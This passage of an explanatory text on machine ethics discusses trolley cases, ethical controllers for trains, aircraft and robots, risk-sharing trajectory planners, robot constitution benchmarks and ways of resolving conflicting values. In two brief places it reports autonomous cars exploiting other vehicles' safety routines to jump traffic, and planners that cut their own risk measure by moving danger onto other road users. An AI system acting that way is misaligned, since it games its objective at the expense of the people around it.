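| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9.1 m | The car has already stopped |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m | About 40 km/h |

The decision that matters most for the child is the choice of speed, and the car makes it before she appears.

Himmelreich suspects that the conditions for a trolley case can hardly all be true at once. If a collision is unavoidable because the car's systems have failed, the car probably can't choose whom to hit either. If the car works properly and is slow enough to choose, hitting a wall will probably only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian may kill them, so the two harms are not equal. At a speed that would certainly kill the passenger, there is probably no time left to steer. He claims only that the conditions might be inconsistent, since this depends on engineering facts that he can't settle.

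He rejects the simpler argument that trolley cases are too rare to matter. Suppose a trolley case, or something close to it, occurs once every 500 million kilometres. A person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year will almost certainly never meet one, but a fleet that drives 5 billion kilometres a year will meet about ten. The software will do something each time, whether or not anyone has thought about it beforehand.

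His main point is that the ethics of self-driving cars lies mostly in ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing or turning left at a junction. These situations matter because designers must make precise choices that apply to every car in the fleet. A human driver can "take it easy" near a school without deciding what that means, but a designer has to choose a number or a method that produces one.

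"Just brake" also leaves out the trade-off between safety and travel time. The car in the table is safer at 30 km/h than at 50, and it would be safer still at 10. If it only minimised risk, it would never drive at all. Driving a kilometre at 30 takes 48 seconds longer than at 50, so a fleet that makes a million such trips a day would add about 13,000 hours a day to its passengers' travel time. Somebody has to decide how much of their time a small reduction in the risk to children is worth. Himmelreich thinks that trolley cases tend to invite a personal moral answer where a political one is needed, and choosing a speed that affects a whole town seems a good example.

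A crash in January 2026 raised this question in practice. A child ran into the road from behind a tall parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo robotaxi hit the child. Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. If that is right, the car did "just brake", and did so better than most people could. NHTSA still opened an investigation, partly to find out whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

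Waymo's figures cover what the car did after the child appeared, but the regulator was also asking about the seconds before. A company that refuses to let its cars choose between victims may still have to answer that question. It could do so with a requirement that involves no philosophy, such as a maximum speed past a school gate when children are nearby, which a test engineer could check in an afternoon.

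## Ethical controllers: how they work and what their tests show

An ethical controller is for situations in which nobody could weigh the competing interests beforehand, or in which the answer depends on facts that only the machine has at the time. A car needs no ethical reasoning to obey a speed limit near a school, because its designers have already weighed the children's safety against the passengers' time. Trentesaux and Karnouskos designed an ethical controller for trains and factories and tested it in two simulations. Other researchers have built controllers for aircraft, small robots and cars that work quite differently.

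### From the alarm to the decision

Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose a controller that monitors events, such as a fire alarm, and the system's own state, such as a train's position and speed. A classifier labels each combination of event and state as normal, known but ethically risky, or unknown.

In a normal situation, the ordinary control software proposes an action and a safety filter limits it, for instance by capping a speed command.

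When ethics is at risk in a situation the designers foresaw, the controller applies rules they wrote in advance. If the rules allow several actions, it tests them in a digital twin, a running simulation of the system and its surroundings, and picks the one with the best predicted results. If every action breaks a rule, it uses the twin to look for the action that most limits the ethical risk.

If the classifier doesn't recognise the situation, no rule applies, so the controller runs a short list of default behaviours in the twin and chooses the best one.

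Whenever the controller has used the twin, it logs the decision and the data behind it before acting. Investigators can later use the log to reconstruct why the train stopped where it did, and designers can use it to write a rule for a situation that was previously unknown. Trentesaux and Karnouskos would like the controller to rely on its default behaviours as rarely as possible, so a fleet that works well should use them less every year.

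The controllers depend heavily on the classifier, but neither simulation tests it, because both start from the correct class. If the classifier labels a fire as normal, the train gets only a speed cap. Unknown situations are harder still, because the software has to detect that they match none of its classes. If a plant's designers planned for one fire, the software might treat two fires as one fire with two alarms, apply the usual rule and never consult the twin.

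### Ninety passengers and thirty-seven workers

The twins for both simulations run in NetLogo, a program for modelling crowds of simple agents. The train's twin starts with the positions of the passengers, a map of the line and the condition of the train. The designers allow the train three responses to a fire in a tunnel: stop immediately, stop at the end of the tunnel, or stop 300 metres beyond it.

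For an immediate stop, the twin opens the doors at once, and the passengers look for a safe spot in the tunnel or try to leave it while the fire spreads. For the later stops, the fire spreads through the moving coaches with the doors shut, and the passengers move towards the doors. Outside the tunnel, any place away from the train counts as safe.

Two fires break out in the plant at the same time, but the designers had considered only one. The standard response is to sound the alarm and open all the doors, and the workers then head for the nearest exit. The controller compares this response with three alternatives that also advise the workers to leave by a particular door.

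| Simulation | Response | Saved | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 90 passengers | Stop immediately | 63 | 27 |
| | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| | Stop 300 m beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |
| Plant, 37 workers | Alarm, all doors open | 28 | 9 |
| | Alarm, advice to go west | 32 | 5 |
| | Alarm, advice to go east | 12 | 25 |
| | Alarm, advice to go north | 21 | 16 |

So the train stops at the end of the tunnel and the plant sends its workers west. Trentesaux and Karnouskos take the results as evidence that people may fare worse if designers leave such mechanisms out. They also warn readers not to take the simulations literally, because the fire model lacks realism, the simulated people are purely reactive, and the aim was to illustrate how the controller works.

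### What the simulations measure

Even with better models, the comparison would be limited by how both twins measure harm. They count a person as dead once the temperature passes a threshold, and as unharmed otherwise. They ignore smoke, although the main reason not to stop in a tunnel is that passengers may choke there. Adding smoke would probably make the immediate stop look even worse. Smoke could also kill people shut in the coaches on the way to the exit, so its effect on the 84 survivors is hard to guess.

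Trentesaux and Karnouskos give one result for each response and mention no repeated runs. As a rough check, suppose each passenger survives independently, with the probability that the simulation implies. If *n* people face two responses with survival rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the difference between the numbers saved has a standard deviation of

√(*n p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *n p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

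The standard deviation for the two later stops is about 3.5 passengers. Their results differ by only one passenger, which is too few to support the article's conclusion that the train shouldn't run far past the exit. The gap of 21 between stopping immediately and stopping at the exit is more than four standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the plant, the gain from going west is four workers, which is not convincing when the standard deviation is about 3.3. People in a fire also tend to survive or die together, which would make the results vary even more.

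The simulated workers all obey, but real workers may head for the door they use every day or go back for a colleague. If only half followed the advice and the rest behaved as they do with a plain alarm, the gain would shrink, perhaps to about two.

Bad advice would also do much more damage than good advice does good. Sending everyone west saves four more workers than the alarm alone, whereas sending everyone east loses sixteen. Suppose a faulty sensor sometimes makes the controller choose east, and otherwise it chooses west. If it is right with probability *p*, it matches the alarm only when

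32*p* + 12(1 − *p*) ≥ 28,

or when *p* is at least 0.8. A controller that picked the right door three times in four would be worse than no controller, as long as the workers trusted it.

The two later stops are 300 metres apart, which a train at 100 km/h covers in about eleven seconds. The twin also has to finish its simulations well within that time and repeat them as the fire develops. Trentesaux and Karnouskos list this among the unsolved problems.

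A safety engineer could fairly claim these results for her own field, since both twins measure only the number of deaths, and reducing deaths has always been her job. She might add that the comparison is unfair to her because the ordinary train has only one permitted response. The fixed rule "In a tunnel, stop at the exit" would save the same 84 people without a classifier or a twin. To show that the twin is worth having, somebody would have to simulate many different tunnels and fires and compare the controller with the best fixed rule.

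Showing that the ethics is worth having would take a different experiment. It would compare two controllers with the same twin and the same options, one that only minimises deaths and one that also meets some ethical requirement. The interesting cases are those in which they choose differently. Suppose the six people who die after a stop at the exit are all wheelchair users who could not reach the doors, while a stop further on kills seven people of all kinds. The controller that only minimises deaths would stop at the exit. Many people would want a reason for that choice, but the twin in the article reports only totals, so its results would not show that all six were wheelchair users.

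Trentesaux and Karnouskos would not be very troubled by the safety engineer's claim. They regard safety as a key element of machine ethics, and they acknowledge that the measure was easy to choose because societies agree that loss of life should be minimized. They expect the choice to be much harder where cultures disagree about what matters. So they tested their controller where the ethical part of its task was easiest.

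The "rules" in the train example are also unusual as duties, because a train can't both stop immediately and stop at the end of the tunnel. They are a list of permitted options, and the controller chooses among them purely by results. The list is still useful because lawyers and fire officers can approve three stopping places in advance, and the controller can't choose any others.

### Forbidding actions and ranking them

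*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. A machine did not have to be built to be included, only described in enough detail that somebody could build it. Two philosophers and a computer scientist tried to identify the ethical theory behind each machine, but after several rounds of discussion they still disagreed about four of the papers. It is usually easier to say how a controller selects actions than which moral philosophy it represents.

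The simplest mechanism is a veto. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, which checks each plan against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any plan that breaks them. Nallur explains that such constraints are attractive because, if the software enforces one correctly, the forbidden state never occurs and the robot can report which constraint stopped it. Arkin's design also includes an "ethical adaptor", modelled on moral emotions, which changes the robot's behaviour in response to its results.

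The governor has trouble with principles that require judgement. The laws of war forbid attacks that harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, and Nallur thinks no known governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. The evidence for Arkin's design comes from simulation.

A governor suits industrial constraints such as "Never open the doors while the train is moving", which a sensor can check. But a governor can only rule actions out. If the rules for the burning train forbid both stopping in a tunnel and continuing with a fire aboard, the governor blocks both.

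Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, avoid this with a controller for an unmanned aircraft that may violate an ethical concern when no better option is available. In normal flight, the aircraft follows plans that engineers have already checked against the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or the current one isn't working, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the concerns it might violate. The aircraft then compares the plans by the most serious concern each might violate. If two plans tie, it counts how many concerns of that rank each would violate.

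One of their examples, which they developed with a retired air force navigator and a private pilot, is an aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, lights run along both sides, and a staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right. A higher rank means a more serious concern.

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank | Most serious |
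|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a person (3) | 3 |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The aircraft turns left, and few people would disagree with that choice. The method is less convincing when the risks are unequal, because it accounts only for whether a plan risks violating a concern, not for how likely or extensive the damage would be. It ranks a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person as worse than the certain destruction of the aircraft and a row of lights.

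The ranking is also easy to get wrong. The paper's program listing for this example numbers the four concerns in the opposite order, with the manned aircraft at 1 and damage to the unmanned one at 4. If the unmanned aircraft applied the paper's definition to those numbers, it would continue straight into the manned one. The reversal is presumably a slip in the listing, since the aircraft that Dennis and colleagues describe turns left. It illustrates Nallur's worry that a small error in such code could reverse a machine's priorities.

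Dennis and colleagues verified their design with model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of another program. They report that the aircraft behaves unethically only when no more ethical plan is available. This guarantee depends on the plans the aircraft receives and how they are labelled, so if the planner overlooks the person on the grass, the aircraft can turn right and still satisfy the proof. The prototype used a stand-in planner with answers written for each scenario.

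A later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), concedes that there is no obvious way to implement the human understanding of ethics in a computer. Nallur objects that the method assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. In the brake failure, however, the aircraft compares three plans. Nallur is partly right about contexts, because the aircraft can have a different ranking for each phase of flight but someone has to list the phases beforehand.

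### Robots that predict who will be hurt

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine", which simulates each possible next action and estimates how dangerous it would be for the robot and any people nearby. A robot that could work out the consequences of its actions this way would not need a planner to label them. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole, and a score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

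| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous to the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. A robot following an ordinary safety rule against collisions would have let her fall.

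Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. A second e-puck, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the human. The engine ran twice a second on a laptop that simulated events about 600 times faster than they happen. In each half-second it could therefore simulate about 300 seconds, enough to project each of thirty actions ten seconds ahead. The hole was virtual, and overhead equipment tracked the robots' positions.

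On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. It also rescued a single stand-in human in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time, which works out at 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none.

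Many of the failures occurred because the engine favoured neither stand-in, so the robot tried to reach both and was too late for either. The paper shows one such run step by step. When the robot did succeed, it was usually because of noise. One stand-in had started slightly earlier, so the engine detected danger to it first and the robot went after it. Choosing a stand-in at random would probably have saved more of them.

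Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they left it out because they thought the rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is understandable in a laboratory, but in a product, leaving out the rule would also be a choice, and it would be difficult to defend a robot that lets two people fall because it has no reason to prefer one of them.

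Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to small humanoid robots called NAO. They added an "ethical layer" above the ordinary control software and gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. They used these laws because they wanted a definite set of priorities to test, and they do not claim that the laws are good.

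The layer predicts how far each robot will end up from a dangerous place and converts the distance *d*, in metres, into a safety level:

*S* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>).

The safety level is 0.5 at 25 centimetres from the danger and about 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If an action would leave the human at 0.75 or below (within about 36 centimetres), the human's safety alone determines its score. Above that level, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it is obeying an order. The layer enforces an action only if it scores 0.2 higher than the next-best one, so that small fluctuations don't make the robot keep changing course.

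They ran four experiments of five trials each, again with a second robot in the role of the human.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own destination was dangerous | Went to the safe place |
| The human ordered it to go to the dangerous place | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the danger | Went closer to the danger and stopped the human |
| The human gave an order, then walked towards the danger | Stopped the human, then carried out the order |

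The same program produced all four behaviours, a real achievement for twenty trials in a small arena. But the rescues were easy, because the ethical robot could walk at 8 centimetres a second and the stand-in at only 3, and the stand-in stopped automatically whenever another robot came within half a metre. A person in a hurry might walk round the robot instead. No trial put two stand-ins in danger at once, so the work leaves open the problem that the e-pucks failed to solve.

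*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the e-puck version evaluated every point on a grid, whereas the NAO version sampled a few promising actions, a difference that matters for larger systems. Sampling saves time, but the engine can't choose a good action that it never simulated. The burning plant has the same limitation. Its twin compares only three doors and the plain alarm, so it can't select a plan that sends half of the workers west and the rest north, even if that were best.

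### Proving that a controller keeps to its priorities

Trials can't cover every situation, however many are run, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as a program that a model checker could examine exhaustively. They put a robot, two humans and a hole on a five-by-five grid. At each step, each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

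They proved that the robot always reaches its own goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall, because a human can fall when the hole lies between them and the robot, which would fall in on the way. They did prove that each human is safe from falling if the robot detects that the human is in danger and has a safe path to that human.

A further calculation showed that one of the humans never falls, while the other falls with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32). This happened because the robot always began by moving to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. If it had picked at random among equally good squares, the result would have been different. The engine followed its priorities correctly, but one human still fared far worse because of a detail that nobody had thought of as ethical. Systematic disadvantages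 in larger systems can presumably arise in the same way.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without any particular surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes (the human falls, the human collides, the robot falls, the robot collides), including none. Each action therefore had 16 possible sets of outcomes, and the model checker went through all 65,536 ways of assigning them to the four actions. The engine chose an action that would put the human in the hole only when every other action would have done so too.

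This is far stronger evidence than a laboratory trial, and an engineer could use it in an argument for certification. It proves that the engine applies its ranking, but not that the simulation predicts correctly or that the ranking is a good one. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and state that the priorities have to come from outside. Their ranking always puts harm to humans above harm to the robot, however minor the first and however severe the second, so a robot would let itself be destroyed rather than move slightly too close to somebody. The ranking doesn't account for context. The engine also evaluates only one action ahead, so a harmless step could lead to a position where every remaining action is bad.

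In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) return to the question of which properties a machine ethics system should have, which they still consider open after a decade of proving that machines keep to their priorities. They don't think that collecting values from stakeholders is enough to guarantee that a system is correct, and some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They describe two broad categories of ethical property from their own work and ask other researchers to approach the question more systematically.

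### Sharing out risk on the road

None of these controllers handles probability very well. A car rarely faces a certain harm, such as a fall into a hole. Its options mostly differ by small amounts of already small risks, and a controller that acts only when a person is clearly in danger will miss nearly all of these differences.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that builds ethics into the choice of a car's path. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each imposes on every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. It then combines the principles of keeping total risk low, giving priority to whoever is worst off, treating people equally, and taking account of who is responsible for the risk. It also sets a limit on acceptable risk.

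Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. The figures below are invented, in units of one millionth of a death.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Further out | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

A planner that minimises total risk stays close to the cyclist, while one that protects the worst-off person moves out. A planner can also combine the two measures by multiplying the worst-off person's risk by a weight *w* and adding it to the total. Staying close then scores 10 + 8*w* and moving out scores 12 + 5*w*. The planner picks the lower score, so the car moves out if *w* is greater than two thirds. Measurements on the road can't determine *w*. The advantage over a vaguer policy is that somebody has to write the number down, so a regulator can ask who chose it and why.

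Geisslinger and colleagues believe theirs is the first such planner that follows the twenty recommendations of an expert group advising the European Commission and works in general traffic. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios, a much broader test than one tunnel and one factory, though the results depend on the planner's estimates of probability and harm. Unlike the train simulation, this test covers how risk is divided among road users. A count of deaths would not show this, because two paths with similar totals can put a cyclist at very different risk.

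The goal to "minimise risk" may still leave unclear whose risk the planner counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners can define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. Such a planner can lower its measure of risk by moving danger onto others, which is the transfer that worries Menon and Alexander. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users, which at least lets engineers see how the chosen path changes with each perspective.

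### Written rules for robots run by large AI models

The controllers so far work with a few kinds of harm, such as falls, collisions and fires. A household robot may encounter thousands, including bleach next to the lemonade or a hot pan within a toddler's reach, and engineers can't write a scoring function for each. In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a robot model built on a large AI model trained on text and images. In January 2024 the company presented AutoRT, a system that used rules written in ordinary language to guide which tasks robots took on.

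Charisi and colleagues describe an older system, by Michael and Susan Anderson, that derived rules from examples. It learned ethical preferences from pairs of actions in which one was more ethical than the other. Each action had whole-number scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. An early medical version gave nurses advice, such as to try again to persuade a patient who had refused an antibiotic. It never acted by itself, and nobody tested it with real users.

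*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) does something similar on a much larger scale. A robot constitution is a list of written rules that the AI model consults when it judges an action. The researchers developed automatic ways to generate constitutions and amend them, and the amendment methods can also improve constitutions written by people. They can tailor the rules to a particular place, so a hospital robot and a warehouse robot can have different rules.

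The researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV to compare constitutions, using questions about dangerous situations in text and images. They use "semantic safety" to refer to hazards that a robot can recognise only if it understands what objects are and how people use them. A collision sensor, for example, can't tell bleach from lemonade. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3 per cent agreement with human judgements, higher than with human-written constitutions or with none.

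That leaves roughly one disagreement in six. How serious this is depends on the type of mistake, which can't be determined from a single percentage. On a test of 100 questions, half about dangerous actions and half about harmless ones, a model that wrongly permits 16 dangerous actions scores 84 per cent, and so does a model that wrongly refuses 16 harmless ones. The first model's mistakes might lead to somebody being poisoned, while the second's would only be annoying. A buyer would need both error rates, preferably weighted by how serious the injuries would be.

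*Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on the robot models that Google DeepMind developed alongside the benchmark, also measures agreement as the share of yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's. The company trained Gemini Robotics-ER, its model for reasoning about physical scenes, on questions of this kind. The model performed about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash on visual scenes and on scenarios drawn from real injury reports. The report interprets this as strong understanding of physical safety in both models, and suggests that much of the ability came from general knowledge rather than the special training.

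The follow-up, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), introduced ASIMOV-2.0, with better coverage of rare injuries, computer-generated video, and tasks in which the model must stay within physical constraints. Some questions ask how severe an injury would be, which helps separate serious mistakes from trivial ones. Google DeepMind combines the language model's judgement about hazards with rules for respectful conversation and ordinary low-level systems such as collision avoidance, so a robot that misjudges a scene may still stop before it hits anyone.

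Nurses and factory workers can read rules written in plain language and object to them, which is a clear advantage over the earlier controllers. But nobody can check how a large model interprets those rules the way Dennis and colleagues checked their engine, because there is no short list of combinations to go through. The benchmark also tests a model's answers about scenes more than a robot's conduct. A model may answer correctly that a knife should not lie near a child, but the robot it controls may still put one there because it failed to notice the child.

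Most of these questions are about injury, as in the tunnel and the plant. A robot could score 100 per cent on them and still tell an employer how often its owner drinks, or always serve the loudest person first. The conversation rules in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* cover hate speech and the disclosure of personal information. A test of physical conduct would need similar questions about whom the robot films, whom it keeps waiting and whose orders it follows when two people disagree.

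## What to do when ethics, safety and security conflict

The tests of ethical controllers mostly measured physical injury. A real plant also has to keep intruders out and respect its workers' privacy, and a design that works well for one of these goals can work poorly for another.

### Doors, badges and published rules

Fire safety requires exit doors to unlock when the alarm sounds, while security requires them to stay locked against thieves and saboteurs. In the plant that Trentesaux and Karnouskos simulated, the usual safety rule is to sound the alarm and open all the doors. They mention sabotage as a possible cause of the two fires. Under that rule, a saboteur could use a fire, or perhaps just a false alarm, to open every door in the building.

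A panic bar solves part of this problem, because people can push the door open from the inside while it stays locked from the outside. Firefighters still need a key, though, and somebody can steal it. Protection against one threat can also create another. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that attackers can't force open. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings aircraft used such a door to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

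Schmittner, Ma and Gruber, of the Austrian Institute of Technology, want engineers to look for such conflicts early. In their method, engineers divide a system into parts, list the ways each part could fail or be attacked, and trace the effects on the whole system. They then settle the safety and security goals together at the start of the design phase. For the plant's doors, the same analysis would include a lock that stays shut in a fire and a false alarm that opens the lock, so one team would have to deal with both.

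Ethics conflicts with safety when the plant guides workers out of a fire, because it has to track their locations. If it keeps the data, the system that locates 37 people in an emergency also shows, over a year, who eats lunch with whom, who visits the union representative, and who is going to the medical room more often. Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose other behaviours that would collect more data. The plant would alert managers when someone's body temperature rises above 39 °C, inform a team leader when a worker makes too many movements that strain the body, and call a security guard when at least two workers shout, run or fight. Each of these alerts could protect somebody, but it also gives information about a worker's body or conduct to someone with power over her.

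Workers may not be able to opt out of tracking. Lindhout and Reniers (2025) reviewed 190 sources in *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors* and found that some sensors now count as safety-critical because robots and people have started to share a workspace. If a robot relies on a worker's badge to avoid hitting her, she can't switch the badge off for privacy without putting herself in danger.

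The ethical demand for openness about how a system makes decisions can conflict with security. People have a reasonable claim to know the rules that govern how a machine treats them, but attackers and cheats can read those rules too. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) describes self-driving cars that get through a traffic jam faster by moving close enough to other vehicles to trigger those vehicles' safety routines. This would be legal, though a human driver would consider it unethical. If a manufacturer published the exact distance at which its cars give way, competitors could exploit it more easily.

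Anyone who knows an autonomous car's rule for giving way can take advantage of it. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This works for an encrypted brake command, but a rule about giving way has no key. Keeping the rule secret, however, makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, and Hamad and Steinhorst list the poor explainability of machine learning as a security challenge. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues treat transparency as a question of what to disclose and to whom. A manufacturer could publish the principle that its cars never force a cyclist off the road and show the exact distances only to an inspector, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

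### Putting one value first

*Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes four strategies designers can use when values conflict: finding the best overall score, setting minimum levels, specifying the values differently, and inventing a design that avoids the conflict. Many engineers use the simpler method of ranking the values and always favouring the highest.

The following example compares three designs for a plant. The scores are invented, out of 10, and higher is better.

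| Design | Safety | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tracking | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Tracking only during an alarm | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| No tracking | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Constant tracking is bad for security because it creates a record of everyone's movements that is worth stealing. Alarm-only tracking is slightly less safe, because sensors that rarely run may break without anyone noticing.

Under a fixed priority, the designer picks the best option on the most important value and looks at the next value only to break a tie. Constant tracking wins if safety comes first, and having no tracking wins if security or privacy does. Alarm-only tracking can't win under any order, because it is second on every value. The designer ranks the values but never compares amounts, so putting safety first means giving up five points of privacy and two of security to gain one point of safety.

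The right order of priorities may also vary between machines. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues recommend putting safety first, but when the three of them separately ranked the ethical requirements for different classes of robot, their rankings differed. They consider privacy more important for a social robot in close contact with people than for a self-driving car. Dennis and colleagues, who used fixed priorities in their consequence engine, admit that these are too simple for homes, where privacy competes with the need to report. A care robot that always put privacy first wouldn't call for help if its owner collapsed, but if reporting always came first, it might tell her daughter each time she drank a glass of wine.

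Still, a fixed priority is easy to check and quick to apply. Lindhout and Reniers note that some automatic safety devices respond within milliseconds, too fast for a human to intervene. A robot arm about to crush a hand should stop without first calculating what else stopping will affect.

### Adding up the scores

A weighted sum compares amounts. The designer multiplies each option's score on a value by a weight for that value's importance, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

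| Weights for safety, security and privacy | Constant tracking | Alarm only | No tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 15 | 21 | **24** |
| 3, 1, 1 | 33 | **37** | 34 |
| 8, 1, 1 | **78** | 77 | 59 |

The same scores can therefore justify any of the three designs, and a manager can easily choose weights that favor the one she already wants. If safety has weight *w* and the other two values have weight 1, the totals are 9*w* + 6 for constant tracking, 8*w* + 13 for alarm-only tracking and 5*w* + 19 for no tracking. No tracking has the highest total when *w* is below 2, alarm-only tracking when *w* is between 2 and 7, and constant tracking when *w* is above 7.

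In his lecture slides *Design for values*, which share their title with his 2024 chapter, Van de Poel warns that a calculation is not necessarily more objective than other methods and that its outcome depends on the measurement scale. His example compares three designs on privacy and explainability. With weights of 3 for privacy and 2 for explainability, the most private design scores highest, but with equal weights it would score below the most explainable one.

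Using a weighted sum assumes that enough of one value can always make up for the loss of another, at a rate that stays the same along the whole scale. The constant rate is doubtful because moving from 2 to 3 on privacy, which might end the filming of changing rooms, could matter much more than moving from 9 to 10. It is also doubtful that every loss can be made up for. Someone who would betray a friend for enough money arguably doesn't understand friendship, and some people feel the same way about trading away dignity or a child's life.

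Cost-benefit analysis is a weighted sum in which every score is an amount of money. The familiar unit is an advantage, but the amounts depend on how the analyst asks for them. People typically demand more money to give up a stretch of countryside, for example, than they would pay to keep it. A company would probably get a lower figure by asking its workers what they would pay to avoid tracking than by asking what it would have to pay them to accept it.

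### What "equal weight" means in practice

In this example, equal weights select the least safe design, so they are not a neutral setting. The plant without tracking scores three points lower on safety than the plant with alarm-only tracking, but three points higher on both security and privacy, so it ranks clearly higher under equal weights. Most people would reject that ranking if the three lost safety points meant that several more people would die in a fire.

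The result also depends on choices that seem unrelated to ethics. If the engineers score safety out of 30 instead of 10, equal weights give totals of 33, 37 and 34, and alarm-only tracking scores highest, even though their judgments haven't changed. If they keep the original scale but split safety into burns and crushing injuries, each with the same scores as before, the totals are 24, 29 and 29, and alarm-only tracking ties with no tracking. A longer list of ethical values would have the opposite effect.

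The demand that ethics and safety have equal weight, the boldest reading of equal standing, has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what a point on each scale stands for. The designers could say, for instance, that one point of safety is one serious injury avoided in ten years, and one point of privacy is a halving of how long the plant keeps location records. They could then argue about whether the two points are worth the same, but they would have little reason to expect so.

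An engineer who distrusts the numbers might keep only the order of the designs on each value and look for a fair way to combine the orders. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method can do this. His theorem is about voting, but it also applies to design if each value counts as a voter. With at least two voters and three options, no method can take every possible set of rankings and always produce a complete, consistent order that meets these conditions:

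- If every value favours one design over another, so does the result.
- The order of two designs doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value dictates the result.

A fixed priority breaks the last condition because the top value is a dictator. A weighted sum avoids the theorem by using the sizes of the differences as well as the order, so it needs scores that people can compare across values. The theorem rules out a general method, but a particular case can still have a good answer. For example, if one design is best on all three values, the designer should choose it.

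### Setting a minimum for each value

Designers can also reject every option that falls below a minimum on any value, a method van de Poel calls satisficing. If the minimum is 6 for each value, alarm-only tracking is the only acceptable option, because constant tracking falls short on security and privacy, and having no tracking falls short on safety. Designers don't have to decide how much privacy is worth in units of safety to use this method, but it only sorts designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones and doesn't fully rank them.

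However, the minimum needs a justification, because it affects which designs pass. If it is 5, the no-tracking design also passes, and the designers still have to choose between two options. If it is 7, all three designs fail. A sharp limit can also give strange results. With a minimum of 6, a new design that scores 10 for safety, 10 for privacy and 5.9 for security would fail, while alarm-only tracking would pass with 8, 6 and 7.

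Minimum levels are most convincing when they come from outside the project, such as from a law, a technical standard or a duty few people dispute. After governments banned the refrigerant CFC-12 for damaging the ozone layer, engineers looked for a replacement with acceptable toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime. They took the toxicity and flammability limits from an existing safety code. Of the main candidates, only HFC-134a met all three limits.

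A related method is to choose the design whose lowest score is highest. This is again alarm-only tracking, with a lowest score of 6, compared with 5 for no tracking and 2 for constant tracking. Unlike setting minimum levels, this method involves comparing values with one another, because it requires treating a 5 for safety as worse than a 6 for security.

### Redesigning the system so that the conflict goes away

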